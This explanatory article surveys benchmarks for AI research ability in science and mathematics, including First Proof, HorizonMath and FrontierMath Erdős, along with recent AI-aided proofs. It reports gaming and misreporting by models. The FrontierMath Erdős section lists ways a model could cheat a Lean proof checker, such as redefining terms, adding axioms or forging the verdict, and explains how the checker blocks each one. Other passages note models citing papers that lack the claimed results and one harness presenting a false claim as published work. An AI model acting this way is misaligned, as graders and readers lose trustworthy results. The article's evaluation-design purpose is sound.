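Each answer in FrontierScience's Olympiad track is a number, a formula or a short phrase. In one physics problem, two large masses circle each other, and the answer is a short formula that locates a point on the line through them where a small third mass would stay in place relative to both.

The Research track has longer tasks, each meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours. A grader marks the open-ended answer against a rubric, a list of specific conditions worth 10 points in total. In the example in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), the model must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in phthalocyanines, a family of dyes, alters the molecule's properties, and how chemists make the altered versions. One of the ten points is for a reaction that joins four smaller units. An answer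 earns the full point if it describes the reaction correctly and explains how the size of the metal ions present affects what forms. Naming the reaction without that explanation earns half a point, and a wrong description earns nothing.

OpenAI prints part of a sample answer and its marks. The answer earned only 2.5 of the six points shown, and full marks on the four not shown would have brought it to 6.5, below the pass mark of 7. A reader without a chemistry degree might well have passed it, because it is fluent and well organised, with headings and the right vocabulary.

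GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track in December 2025. The pass mark makes a real gap look larger, because a model that earned 6.5 points on every task would fall below the mark each time and score 0%, even though it had done most of the work. These scores also predate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and scores on the other benchmarks have risen so fast that the best models now probably score above 25%.

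Rubrics also have a weakness, because some conditions require a particular equation or explanation, and a sound answer that takes another approach may lose points. GPT-5 marked the answers, and Wang and colleagues report that model graders' marks did not differ meaningfully from people's. That agreement suggests that the grader follows the rubric, but it doesn't show whether the rubric gives points for the right things.

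### Uneven results within a subject

A single score for chemistry can hide very different abilities. For the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) benchmark, more than 30 researchers wrote 1,125 questions around 43 situations from their own research. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* gives GPT-5's average as 0.66, where 1 means every answer is right. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 0.85 in planning syntheses, which means working backwards from a desired molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. It scored only 0.23 in working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a measurement that produces a pattern of peaks depending on how the atoms are arranged.

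A project that needs both jobs is likely to fail at the weaker one, so the average doesn't reliably show whether GPT-5 could finish it. Asking several models and taking the majority answer wouldn't help much, because the best models from four companies tended to get the same questions wrong, often with the same wrong answer.

SDE's published results cover GPT-5 and its contemporaries, so 0.23 is a 2025 figure. Newer models have improved on other science tests, but unevenly. OpenAI's own scores rose from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, a test for agents, but only from 47.4% to 49.3% on its internal test of medicinal chemistry. A new model that is much better at one job can therefore easily still be weak at another.

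### From "can it reason?" to "how much?"

People on both sides of the argument about whether language models can reason cite test scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no question with a measurement of what each test question demands. Its method, ADeLe, rates a question on 18 scales, including quantitative reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and the volume of work. A rating of 0 means a negligible demand, and 5+ means a demand beyond the highest level that the rubric describes (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed closely with those of a human panel on a sample.

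One question in the collection is whether there is a polynomial $P(x,y,z)$ with whole-number coefficients that produces every positive whole number that is not a perfect square, and no positive perfect square, when $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positive whole numbers.

The answer is yes. Every non-square lies between two neighbouring squares, $x^2$ and $(x+1)^2$, so it equals $x^2+y$ for some $y$ from 1 to $2x$. One polynomial that works is

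$$P = (x^2+y)\left(1-(y+z-2x-1)^2\right)$$

When $y+z=2x+1$, the second bracket is 1 and $y$ is at most $2x$, so $P$ is a non-square. Otherwise the bracket is zero or negative, and so is $P$. Setting $x=2$, $y=3$ and $z=2$ gives 7.

This is hard to think of, though checking it takes only school algebra. The human panel and GPT-4o both rated the question 5 for quantitative reasoning, and GPT-4o failed to solve it. A medical question about the best manual treatment for back pain in a patient whose cancer has spread to the bone also has a top rating of 5, but for applied knowledge, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. A third question asks for the length of a 4 by 6 cm picture enlarged to a width of 10 cm, and none of its 18 ratings is above 2. An ordinary benchmark would give one point for each of the three questions.

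The ratings also give the model a score. Microsoft's *ADeLe* defines a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in quantitative reasoning would solve about half the questions at level 4, most of those at level 2 and few at level 5. This explains how one small model could get 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a contest-mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on the hard half. Its ability lay between the difficulty levels of the two halves, and someone could have cited either score as proof of whether it can reason.

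Zhou and colleagues also rated "reasoning" benchmarks. Most questions in MATH-500 are at levels 2 to 3 for reasoning, and those from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad are at 4 to 5. GPQA is at about level 3 for reasoning, but its demands on knowledge are much higher, so the rise in GPQA scores from 39% to 96% is better evidence of expert knowledge than of advanced reasoning.

The scales also separate long work from hard work. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models' accuracy collapses on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time. Five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023, but the rule for choosing a move is the same. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right and never repairs a mistake would finish the five-disc puzzle 97% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time. Zhou and colleagues find that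 larger puzzles mainly demand more volume, while the level of reasoning they demand changes much less.

Microsoft reports that the method is about 88% accurate at predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will answer a new question correctly. Its predictions were less good for unfamiliar kinds of test. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time on familiar material, averaged over 15 models, and 75% to 81% of the time on tasks or benchmarks the predictor had not seen. Guessing would give 50%. Research would be even less like the material the predictor has seen.

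### Choices made before the test begins

ADeLe rates a question as written, without counting the work of coming up with it. Before anyone could solve the polynomial problem, someone had to ask whether such a polynomial exists and decide it was worth finding out. Critics of known-answer tests object that the question writer has already made the hardest choices, as in the exam question based on the doctor's study.

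Requiring a short answer further limits which problems can be used. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by someone who helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, reports that it was surprisingly hard to make creative problems in that format. A model that can run code may also compute a few small cases, spot the pattern and submit the right formula without being able to prove it.

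SDE tested part of this objection by supplementing its questions with eight projects in which a model proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its ideas. Models that did well on questions about planning syntheses proposed routes that didn't work. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on questions about transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom, but found the best candidates among millions of possibilities. The researchers think systematic searching mattered more in that project than precise knowledge. Eight projects are not many, but they suggest that a model can do useful research despite a low question score, or fail at it despite a high one.

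Defenders of these tests reply that they are cheap and repeatable, and that their scores can be compared. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on*, running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam cost about $2,200, or less than a dollar a question. The attempts on Erdős's conjectures described earlier cost a hundred times as much. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, it could publish new scores for older models on the corrected problems. Researchers can't repeat a discovery to compare models in this way. Comparable scores also show trends. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that developers need about six times less computation each year to train a model to the same level.

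These are good reasons to keep using such tests, and Epoch gives another in its article on classic benchmarks. When an agent fails at a long task, a reasoning test can help show whether it failed because it couldn't reason through a problem along the way. But none of these reasons answers the objection, because even a cheap and precise test of this kind measures only how well a model answers exam questions.

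GPT-6 Astra's results varied widely with the choice of problems. It solved all but one of the private Tier 4 problems, yet a pre-release version settled only 2 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős at the first attempt. Some of that difference is due to difficulty, since mathematicians had already failed to settle those conjectures and the model also had to write its proofs in Lean. But a Tier 4 problem, unlike an open conjecture, is guaranteed to have a definite answer that somebody has already found with known methods. First Proof, a test built from unpublished problems, lies in between, because a proof exists but the model has to write it out in full.

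## How can a model be tested on proofs that nobody has published?

This kind of test needs problems with no published proof and a way to decide whether a new proof is right. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved without publishing the proofs, and experts check the answers. HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems use open problems whose solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. FrontierMath Erdős also uses open problems but requires a proof in Lean.

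### Unpublished problems

First Proof began as an informal experiment in February 2026, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues shared ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). They kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could work on the questions. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the models together solved at least six, but some answers were nearly impossible to check, and in some cases nobody could tell how much people had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that for some problems a person selected the best of a few attempts for the company to enter, and picking the correct proof out of several is already part of the work.

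The organisers tightened the rules for the second batch in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains ten problems from research mathematicians, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never been online. The mathematicians could discuss their problems with an AI system only through a service that kept no copy of the conversation. They tried several leading models on each candidate problem for up to 30 minutes, and the organisers dropped two candidates because published results gave a quick answer. The models solved none of the remaining ten.

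First Proof then ran the four entrants itself. Each had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help, and could use only publicly available models. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days to referee the 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Every submission carried a random animal name so that the referees didn't know which system had written it. Referees could call a submission essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it, and the first two verdicts counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction.

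Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University that mainly called GPT-5.5 Pro and could consult other companies' models. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, credits ProofCouncil with solving six or seven problems and GPT-5.5 Pro alone with four or five. The counts are ranges because some answers were on the border between a pass and a fail. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186 and GPT-5.5 Pro's cost $117.

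One of the problems can be stated as a company vote. Several shareholders own different portions of a company, and each votes yes with probability $p$, independently of the others. For which values of $p$ do the yes voters own at least a fraction $p$ of the company with probability at least $p$, however the shares are divided?

The statement fails at $p = 0.6$. With two equal shareholders, both must vote yes, which has a chance of only 0.36. It also fails at $p = 0.4$, because with three equal shareholders at least two must vote yes, and the chance of that is about 0.35. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, suspected that the statement holds for every $p$ up to 1/3. They had proved it only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, by connecting it to a conjecture almost forty years old.

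ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the statement for $p = 2/k$, where $k$ is any whole number 6 or greater, and the referees thought this was new. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, based its proof on a false claim that it presented as a consequence of published work, and the referees constructed a counterexample. An answer key would have been little use here, because ProofCouncil's result was correct but different from the authors' own, and the other answer was wrong in a step that only a specialist was likely to question.

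An unpublished problem can also closely resemble a published one. For First Proof, the geometer Richard Schwartz wrote a variant of a problem he had solved several years earlier, when he proved that a Möbius band made from a strip of paper must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide. That theorem doesn't directly apply to the variant. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and two copied even his labels without citing the paper. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The three solutions are good evidence that models can adapt a proof but very weak evidence that they could have found the original one.

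The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether the models would solve it. Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent about two weeks on his, using a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Another problem, about an equation with random disturbances, had taken its three authors four to five weeks, but one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. Both problems are small compared with a whole research project. Guth's, for example, was the first of three new steps in an old unpublished paper.

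### Five systems in October

For the third batch, in October, First Proof accepted problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages and tested five systems, again giving each 24 hours. The models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) and the results from *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

| System | Models it ran on | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
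| GPT-6 Astra | one call to the model per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, according to First Proof (2026). That is about $5 for each problem that GPT-6 Astra solved, while the two additional problems that ProofCouncil solved cost more than $900 each. A mathematician might pay that for a proof they really need, but it is a lot to spend on every lemma. ProofCouncil also called other models, so the difference isn't purely the effect of a harness. A harness doesn't always help, since MerLean, which was built around GPT-6 Astra, passed three fewer problems than a single call to that model.

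Ten problems are too few for fine comparisons. A system that solves 70% of such problems on average would pass nine or ten out of ten about 15% of the time, so the gap between 9 and 7 could easily be luck. By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each passed two more problems than in June, but both the problems and the scoring had changed, so the gain alone is weak evidence of progress.

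The gap between 9 and 0 is too large to be luck. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone can download), and its run cost about $2,000. All its answers had major errors, and reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from one model in one harness, and MerLean's result shows how much a harness can matter.

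Thirty reviewers graded the October answers, and this time a wrong proof could lose points. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and an average of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. A blank answer or a result presented as partial scored zero.

Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A proof with a 40% chance of being right then earns $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ points on average, so leaving the answer blank is better. At 60% the average is 0.2, so submitting is worthwhile. The rule discourages models from submitting proofs that are probably wrong, which somebody would have to read. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

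Siege, which Anthropic supplied, left five problems blank and passed three of the other five. The published totals count only passes, so a blank scores the same as a wrong answer, although a mathematician would usually prefer the blank. Leaving problems blank can be useful. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that Google's research agent Aletheia returned a solution for fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

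Reviewers scored citation and exposition separately from correctness. They found the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil got full marks for exposition on 4 problems, but about a third of its answers had a negative average score.

A bad citation can hide a gap in a proof. The June referees noticed that systems often worked through the routine parts of a proof in great detail and hurried over the hardest step, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. The missing step may be the whole difficulty of the problem. Feng and colleagues found that training a model to use web search greatly reduced the number of invented papers, but the model still attributed results to real papers that didn't contain them. These errors are harder to catch than invented papers because a reader has to read the cited paper rather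 than just search for it.

### Solutions that are hard to find and easy to check

Expert referees are unnecessary if a program can recognise a solution. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer in 1966:

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Finding these numbers took almost two centuries, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in a minute that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Because checking is so much easier than finding, a benchmark can include problems of this kind that nobody has solved and use a program to check the model's answers.

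HorizonMath has 101 problems of this type, and FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50. Adamczewski and Bloom describe both while arguing for their own benchmark, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the other two. However, Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, and Epoch itself admitted some of the most damaging details.

HorizonMath includes problems that ask for a better solution than the best known one, and others that ask for an object that may not exist. A third group asks for a closed form, which is an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate only as a decimal. For example, the sum

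$$1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots$$

is about 1.644934, and its closed form is $\pi^2/6$. The checker compares the value of the submitted formula with the known decimal to a large number of digits.

A model could cheat by submitting the decimal itself, which would match perfectly but reveal nothing new. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that contain typed-in constants or merely solve an equation numerically. A wrong formula could also match by coincidence. For example, $e^\pi - \pi$ is about 19.9991, so a checker that compared only four digits would accept it as 20. Comparing more digits exposes this coincidence, but agreement to any number of digits is not a proof, so HorizonMath says accepted formulas are best regarded as conjectures until someone proves them.

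Working mathematicians supplied the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, and each problem has its own checking program. Writing these programs is slow and error-prone. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their checkers wouldn't have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. A model could have solved one of them and received no credit, and nobody could have detected the mistake from its score alone.

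Some of the tasks may also be impossible. If Euler had been right, those fifth powers would not exist, and a model's failure to find them would have looked the same as missing a solution that does exist. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the required form. If that is right, a perfect model would score between 60% and 90%.

The greatest limitation is that most open problems can't take this form, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. One example, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member in any such set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction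 of $2^n$. For {3, 5, 6, 7} the fraction is 7/16, or about 44%, and mathematicians found sets with more members that brought it down to 22%.

Refuting this conjecture requires a proof that suitable sets exist for every fraction, however small. A single set is not enough, because if it reached 1%, the limit could still be 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra produced such a proof in Epoch's tests, and the proof does not show how large the sets must be. A program that checks submitted sets could not have accepted it.

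### Proofs in Lean

FrontierMath Erdős can include such problems because it requires a proof instead of an object. Thomas Bloom, a University of Manchester mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose its 68 conjectures from 652 problems that were open in August 2026. He had criticised the use of his catalogue as a benchmark because the problems vary hugely in difficulty, and some that AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

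Bloom calls the selection very personal and subjective. It favours his own interests and Erdős's, so the benchmark covers only a small part of mathematics. The 68 conjectures are also not quite independent tests. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea about these sets could in principle settle all seven, although Bloom would find that surprising.

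A model can earn a point by either proving or disproving a conjecture, which removes most of the risk that a task is impossible. Some risk remains because, in rare cases, a statement can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's basic assumptions, and nobody can rule this out in advance for every problem on the list.

The model works in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, with no internet access. It has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. When it submits a proof, only the text of that proof passes to a second container, where a program called Comparator checks it. Comparator's designers assumed that a submitter would actively try to cheat, and the arrangement blocks the following methods:

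- The model can alter its own copy of Lean or of the conjecture, but this achieves nothing because the checking happens elsewhere with clean copies.
- It can prove an easier statement that resembles the conjecture. Comparator requires the two statements to be identical.
- It can redefine a term, for example so that every number counts as prime. Comparator requires every definition behind the statement to match the original.
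- It can assume the result, either by adding it as an axiom or by using a placeholder that Lean allows for unfinished proofs. Comparator rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
- It can hide code in the proof that runs during checking and tries to forge the verdict. Comparator confines that code and computes the verdict outside its reach.
- It can switch off some of Lean's own checks. Comparator runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the small central program that verifies each step.

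An accepted proof is therefore almost certainly a valid proof of the Lean statement. The remaining risk is that the Lean statement doesn't match what Erdős meant. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the conjectures, and Epoch used AI to translate the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed. In an earlier project that used Google's translations, the answer to one problem depended on which technical definition of "density", the long-run share of whole numbers that belong to a set, was used. An agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while the statement remained open under a third.

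### The scores and the 17 solutions

At launch in September, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems (3%), with each attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0%.

One of the two solved conjectures is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums you get by adding every pair in a set of $n$ different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of $n$, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. The strongest proof from GPT-6 Astra's several attempts shows that the number grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. The successful attempt in the benchmark run cost $247 and took 16 hours.

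The score of 3% depends on how the harness priced the model's usage. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Most attempts therefore cost well over $500. In one attempt, the model disproved Erdős's conjecture about different sums for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result to keep to the $300 limit. With a slightly larger budget, the score would have been 4%.

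The further attempts, which brought the number of solved conjectures to five, show how much the result of a single attempt depends on chance. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem about prime factors in all four attempts, and the other conjecture from the benchmark run in all six. But it settled the conjecture about sums in only two of four attempts, and each of the remaining two conjectures in one of three. It failed to solve another 56 conjectures in 172 attempts. So the model seems to solve a few problems reliably and a few others occasionally, but it can't solve the large majority on a similar budget.

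By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. That percentage isn't any model's score. The page separates official benchmark runs, Epoch's less systematic attempts and solutions from outside Epoch, which count whether or not AI was involved. Many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI's October release of hundreds of AI-generated proofs. Only the official runs hold the budget and the number of attempts fixed, so only they support comparisons between models.

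Published solutions will also contaminate the benchmark for later models. Epoch plans to remove the problems that were solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest. The comparison will be fair, but the remaining problems will probably be harder, so scores will tend to fall as the list shrinks.

### From an argument to a Lean proof

A model can have the right mathematical idea and still score nothing on FrontierMath Erdős. A mathematician writing an ordinary paper can simply cite a known theorem, but in Lean the theorem has to be in Mathlib, a shared library of results that Lean has already checked. If it isn't there, the model has to prove it first, along with any results it depends on that are also missing from Mathlib.

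Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding the new idea behind it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's result on another Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because one deep theorem it relied on wasn't in Mathlib. If a model had found this proof during a benchmark run, it would almost certainly have spent its $300 budget long before finishing the Lean version.

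The requirement may therefore favour problems with elementary solutions. Bloom describes the proof about prime factors as elementary and reasonably short, and another of the five, a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture in graph theory, as "surprisingly short and elegant". GPT-6 Astra may tend to find arguments of this kind, or the requirement may favour them because they need little from Mathlib. Five solutions aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

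### Comparing the designs

| | Unpublished problems | Objects that a program can check | Lean proofs of open conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | no copy of the proof online, but perhaps a close relative | no known solution at first, but later ones enter training data | no known solution at first, but later ones enter training data |
| Known to be solvable | yes, usually with a short proof | no | almost always true or false within Lean, but perhaps far out of reach |
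| Reach | any field, if the proof fits in a few pages | a small minority of open problems | statements that Mathlib's definitions can express |
| Grading | dozens of experts for each round | cheap, once someone has written a reliable checker | cheap and nearly certain |
| A failure may mean | the model missed a proof that exists | no solution exists, the checker is faulty or the model missed it | the model found no argument, or couldn't formalise it in time |

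The label "open" is less reliable than the table suggests, because it means only that nobody has recorded a solution. Feng and colleagues found that one supposedly open Erdős problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for Chinese high-school students. In the same project, Aletheia addressed 13 problems marked as open, but eight already had solutions in the literature, according to *From Solvers to Research*. Bloom chose well-studied problems for FrontierMath Erdős, so a forgotten solution is less likely there, but that judgement depends on his knowledge of the field. First Proof has a similar weakness, since its organisers can exclude only the closely related results that they or their models find.

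Grading is the main practical disadvantage of unpublished problems. The organisers have to find experts willing to grade each new system, and they can't reuse the problems because First Proof publishes the solutions. Some researchers hope to automate grading. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the June referee reports into a test for automatic graders. It includes only solutions on which the referees agreed, so it omits the borderline cases that made the June totals uncertain.

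Success rates on open problems are hard to interpret without a dependable grader. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), evaluators judged that GPT-6 Astra had solved about 14% of the open problems. They had no known solutions to compare its answers against, so some of the answers they accepted may contain errors they overlooked. The 3% figure from FrontierMath Erdős includes only correct solutions. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different problems.

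Failures are most informative in First Proof, because a complete proof exists and is short. Even there, some failures have nothing to do with mathematics. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that in June its system returned nothing for one problem because its calls to OpenAI's model repeatedly timed out. A failure on FrontierMath Erdős doesn't show that a model can't do research mathematics, because human experts have also failed to settle the conjecture, often for decades. For the same reason, a success there is more impressive than one in First Proof.

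GPT-6 Astra passed 70% of First Proof's October problems at under $4 each but solved only 3% of the Erdős conjectures with a budget of up to $300 each. The Erdős conjectures are harder and also require proofs written in Lean, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the gap each factor explains. Asking the model for Lean proofs of the First Proof problems would help. If it still solved about seven of the ten, Lean is a minor obstacle and the difficulty of the conjectures explains most of the gap. If it solved only one or two, having to write proofs in Lean is probably lowering the Erdős score as well.

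Neither result would show whether a model can come up with a statement worth proving. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing this ability.

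## What do the open problems solved with AI show?

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website because he didn't know of those papers. He called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post.

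Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is literature search, and it is easy to mistake for proving something new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős's Problem 333 on Christmas morning. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. In January 2026, the two friends used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Few people had cared much about either problem, but the results from May onwards were of a different kind.

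### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős studied how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Five points can have at most seven such pairs, but nobody can find the exact maximum for large $n$, so he asked how fast it grows.

A square grid is a good start. With a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains how a finer grid does better. At a spacing of 1/5, each point has 12 such neighbours, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$, so three steps across and four up is a distance of exactly 1. At $1/\sqrt{65}$ it has 16, since 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. But a finer grid with the same number of points covers less area, so more of those neighbours fall outside it. On a 16 by 16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs at distance 1, while $1/\sqrt{65}$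 gives only 912.

The best spacing gave Erdős about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ the maximum is below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For some fixed $\delta>0$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for arbitrarily large $n$.

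The construction starts from Erdős's grid, with each point $(a,b)$ written as the complex number $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. Adding a complex number of length 1 moves any point by exactly one unit, and factoring primes produces such numbers. The prime 5 equals $(2+i)(2-i)$, and dividing the first factor by the second gives $(3+4i)/5$, which has length 1. The prime 13 also splits into two factors, and combining the factors of both primes gives more unit steps. But each extra prime makes the denominator larger, which requires a finer grid, and this is why Erdős's grids gain so little.

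In larger number systems, a single prime can split into many pairs of factors. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof in which the prime 101 splits into $f$ pairs, and $f$ can be as large as one likes. Each pair offers a choice, so the number of steps grows exponentially with $f$, while the denominator stays the same. (Some combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number, but enough of them do.)

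Each number in such a system has $f$ complex coordinates, so the numbers form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The proof takes the grid points in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which puts them on a plane. A step of length 1 in that coordinate has length 1 in every other coordinate too, so it rarely leads far outside the region.

Suppose the region holds $n=A^f$ points, and on average $B^f$ steps from each point end inside it. Ignoring a factor of 2 for counting each pair twice, the number of unit distances is

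$$A^f \cdot B^f = n^{\,1+\log B/\log A}$$

If $A$ were 1,000 and $B$ were 2, the exponent would be about 1.10 no matter how large $f$ became. In the simplified proof, $A$ is so large that the exponent exceeds 1 by only about $6\times10^{-38}$. The mathematician Will Sawin later raised that excess to 0.014.

The hard part is keeping $B$ above 1. As number systems grow, their grids usually become sparser, and this loss can cancel the gain in steps. The proof avoids this with infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of ever larger number systems whose grids don't thin out beyond a fixed limit. Number theorists already knew these towers well and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Mathematicians had also already counted numbers of length 1 in a fixed number system. According to Alon and colleagues, the new idea was to let the system grow without limit.

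The model wrote the mathematical argument in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI did not publish the cost. Gasarch (2026), in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, reports that the writer Gary Marcus considers the proof AI-assisted. Gasarch prefers "AI-generated", though he suspects the two labels are ends of a continuum.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and others later formalized it in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes two published theorems without proving them and is far shorter than the 1.2-million-line version mentioned earlier.

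### The Jacobian conjecture and Astra's ten results

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that turns $(x,y)$ into $(x,\,y+x^2)$ can be reversed by subtracting $x^2$ from the second number. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

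On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he said he had discovered using Claude Fable 5 (Adamczewski and Bloom). Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open, according to Yang-Hui He's survey of AI in mathematics, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). A counterexample of this kind is easy to check because a computer can multiply out the determinant, and two inputs with the same output prove that the map can't be reversed. It is much less clear how many attempts Alpöge made and how much he guided them.

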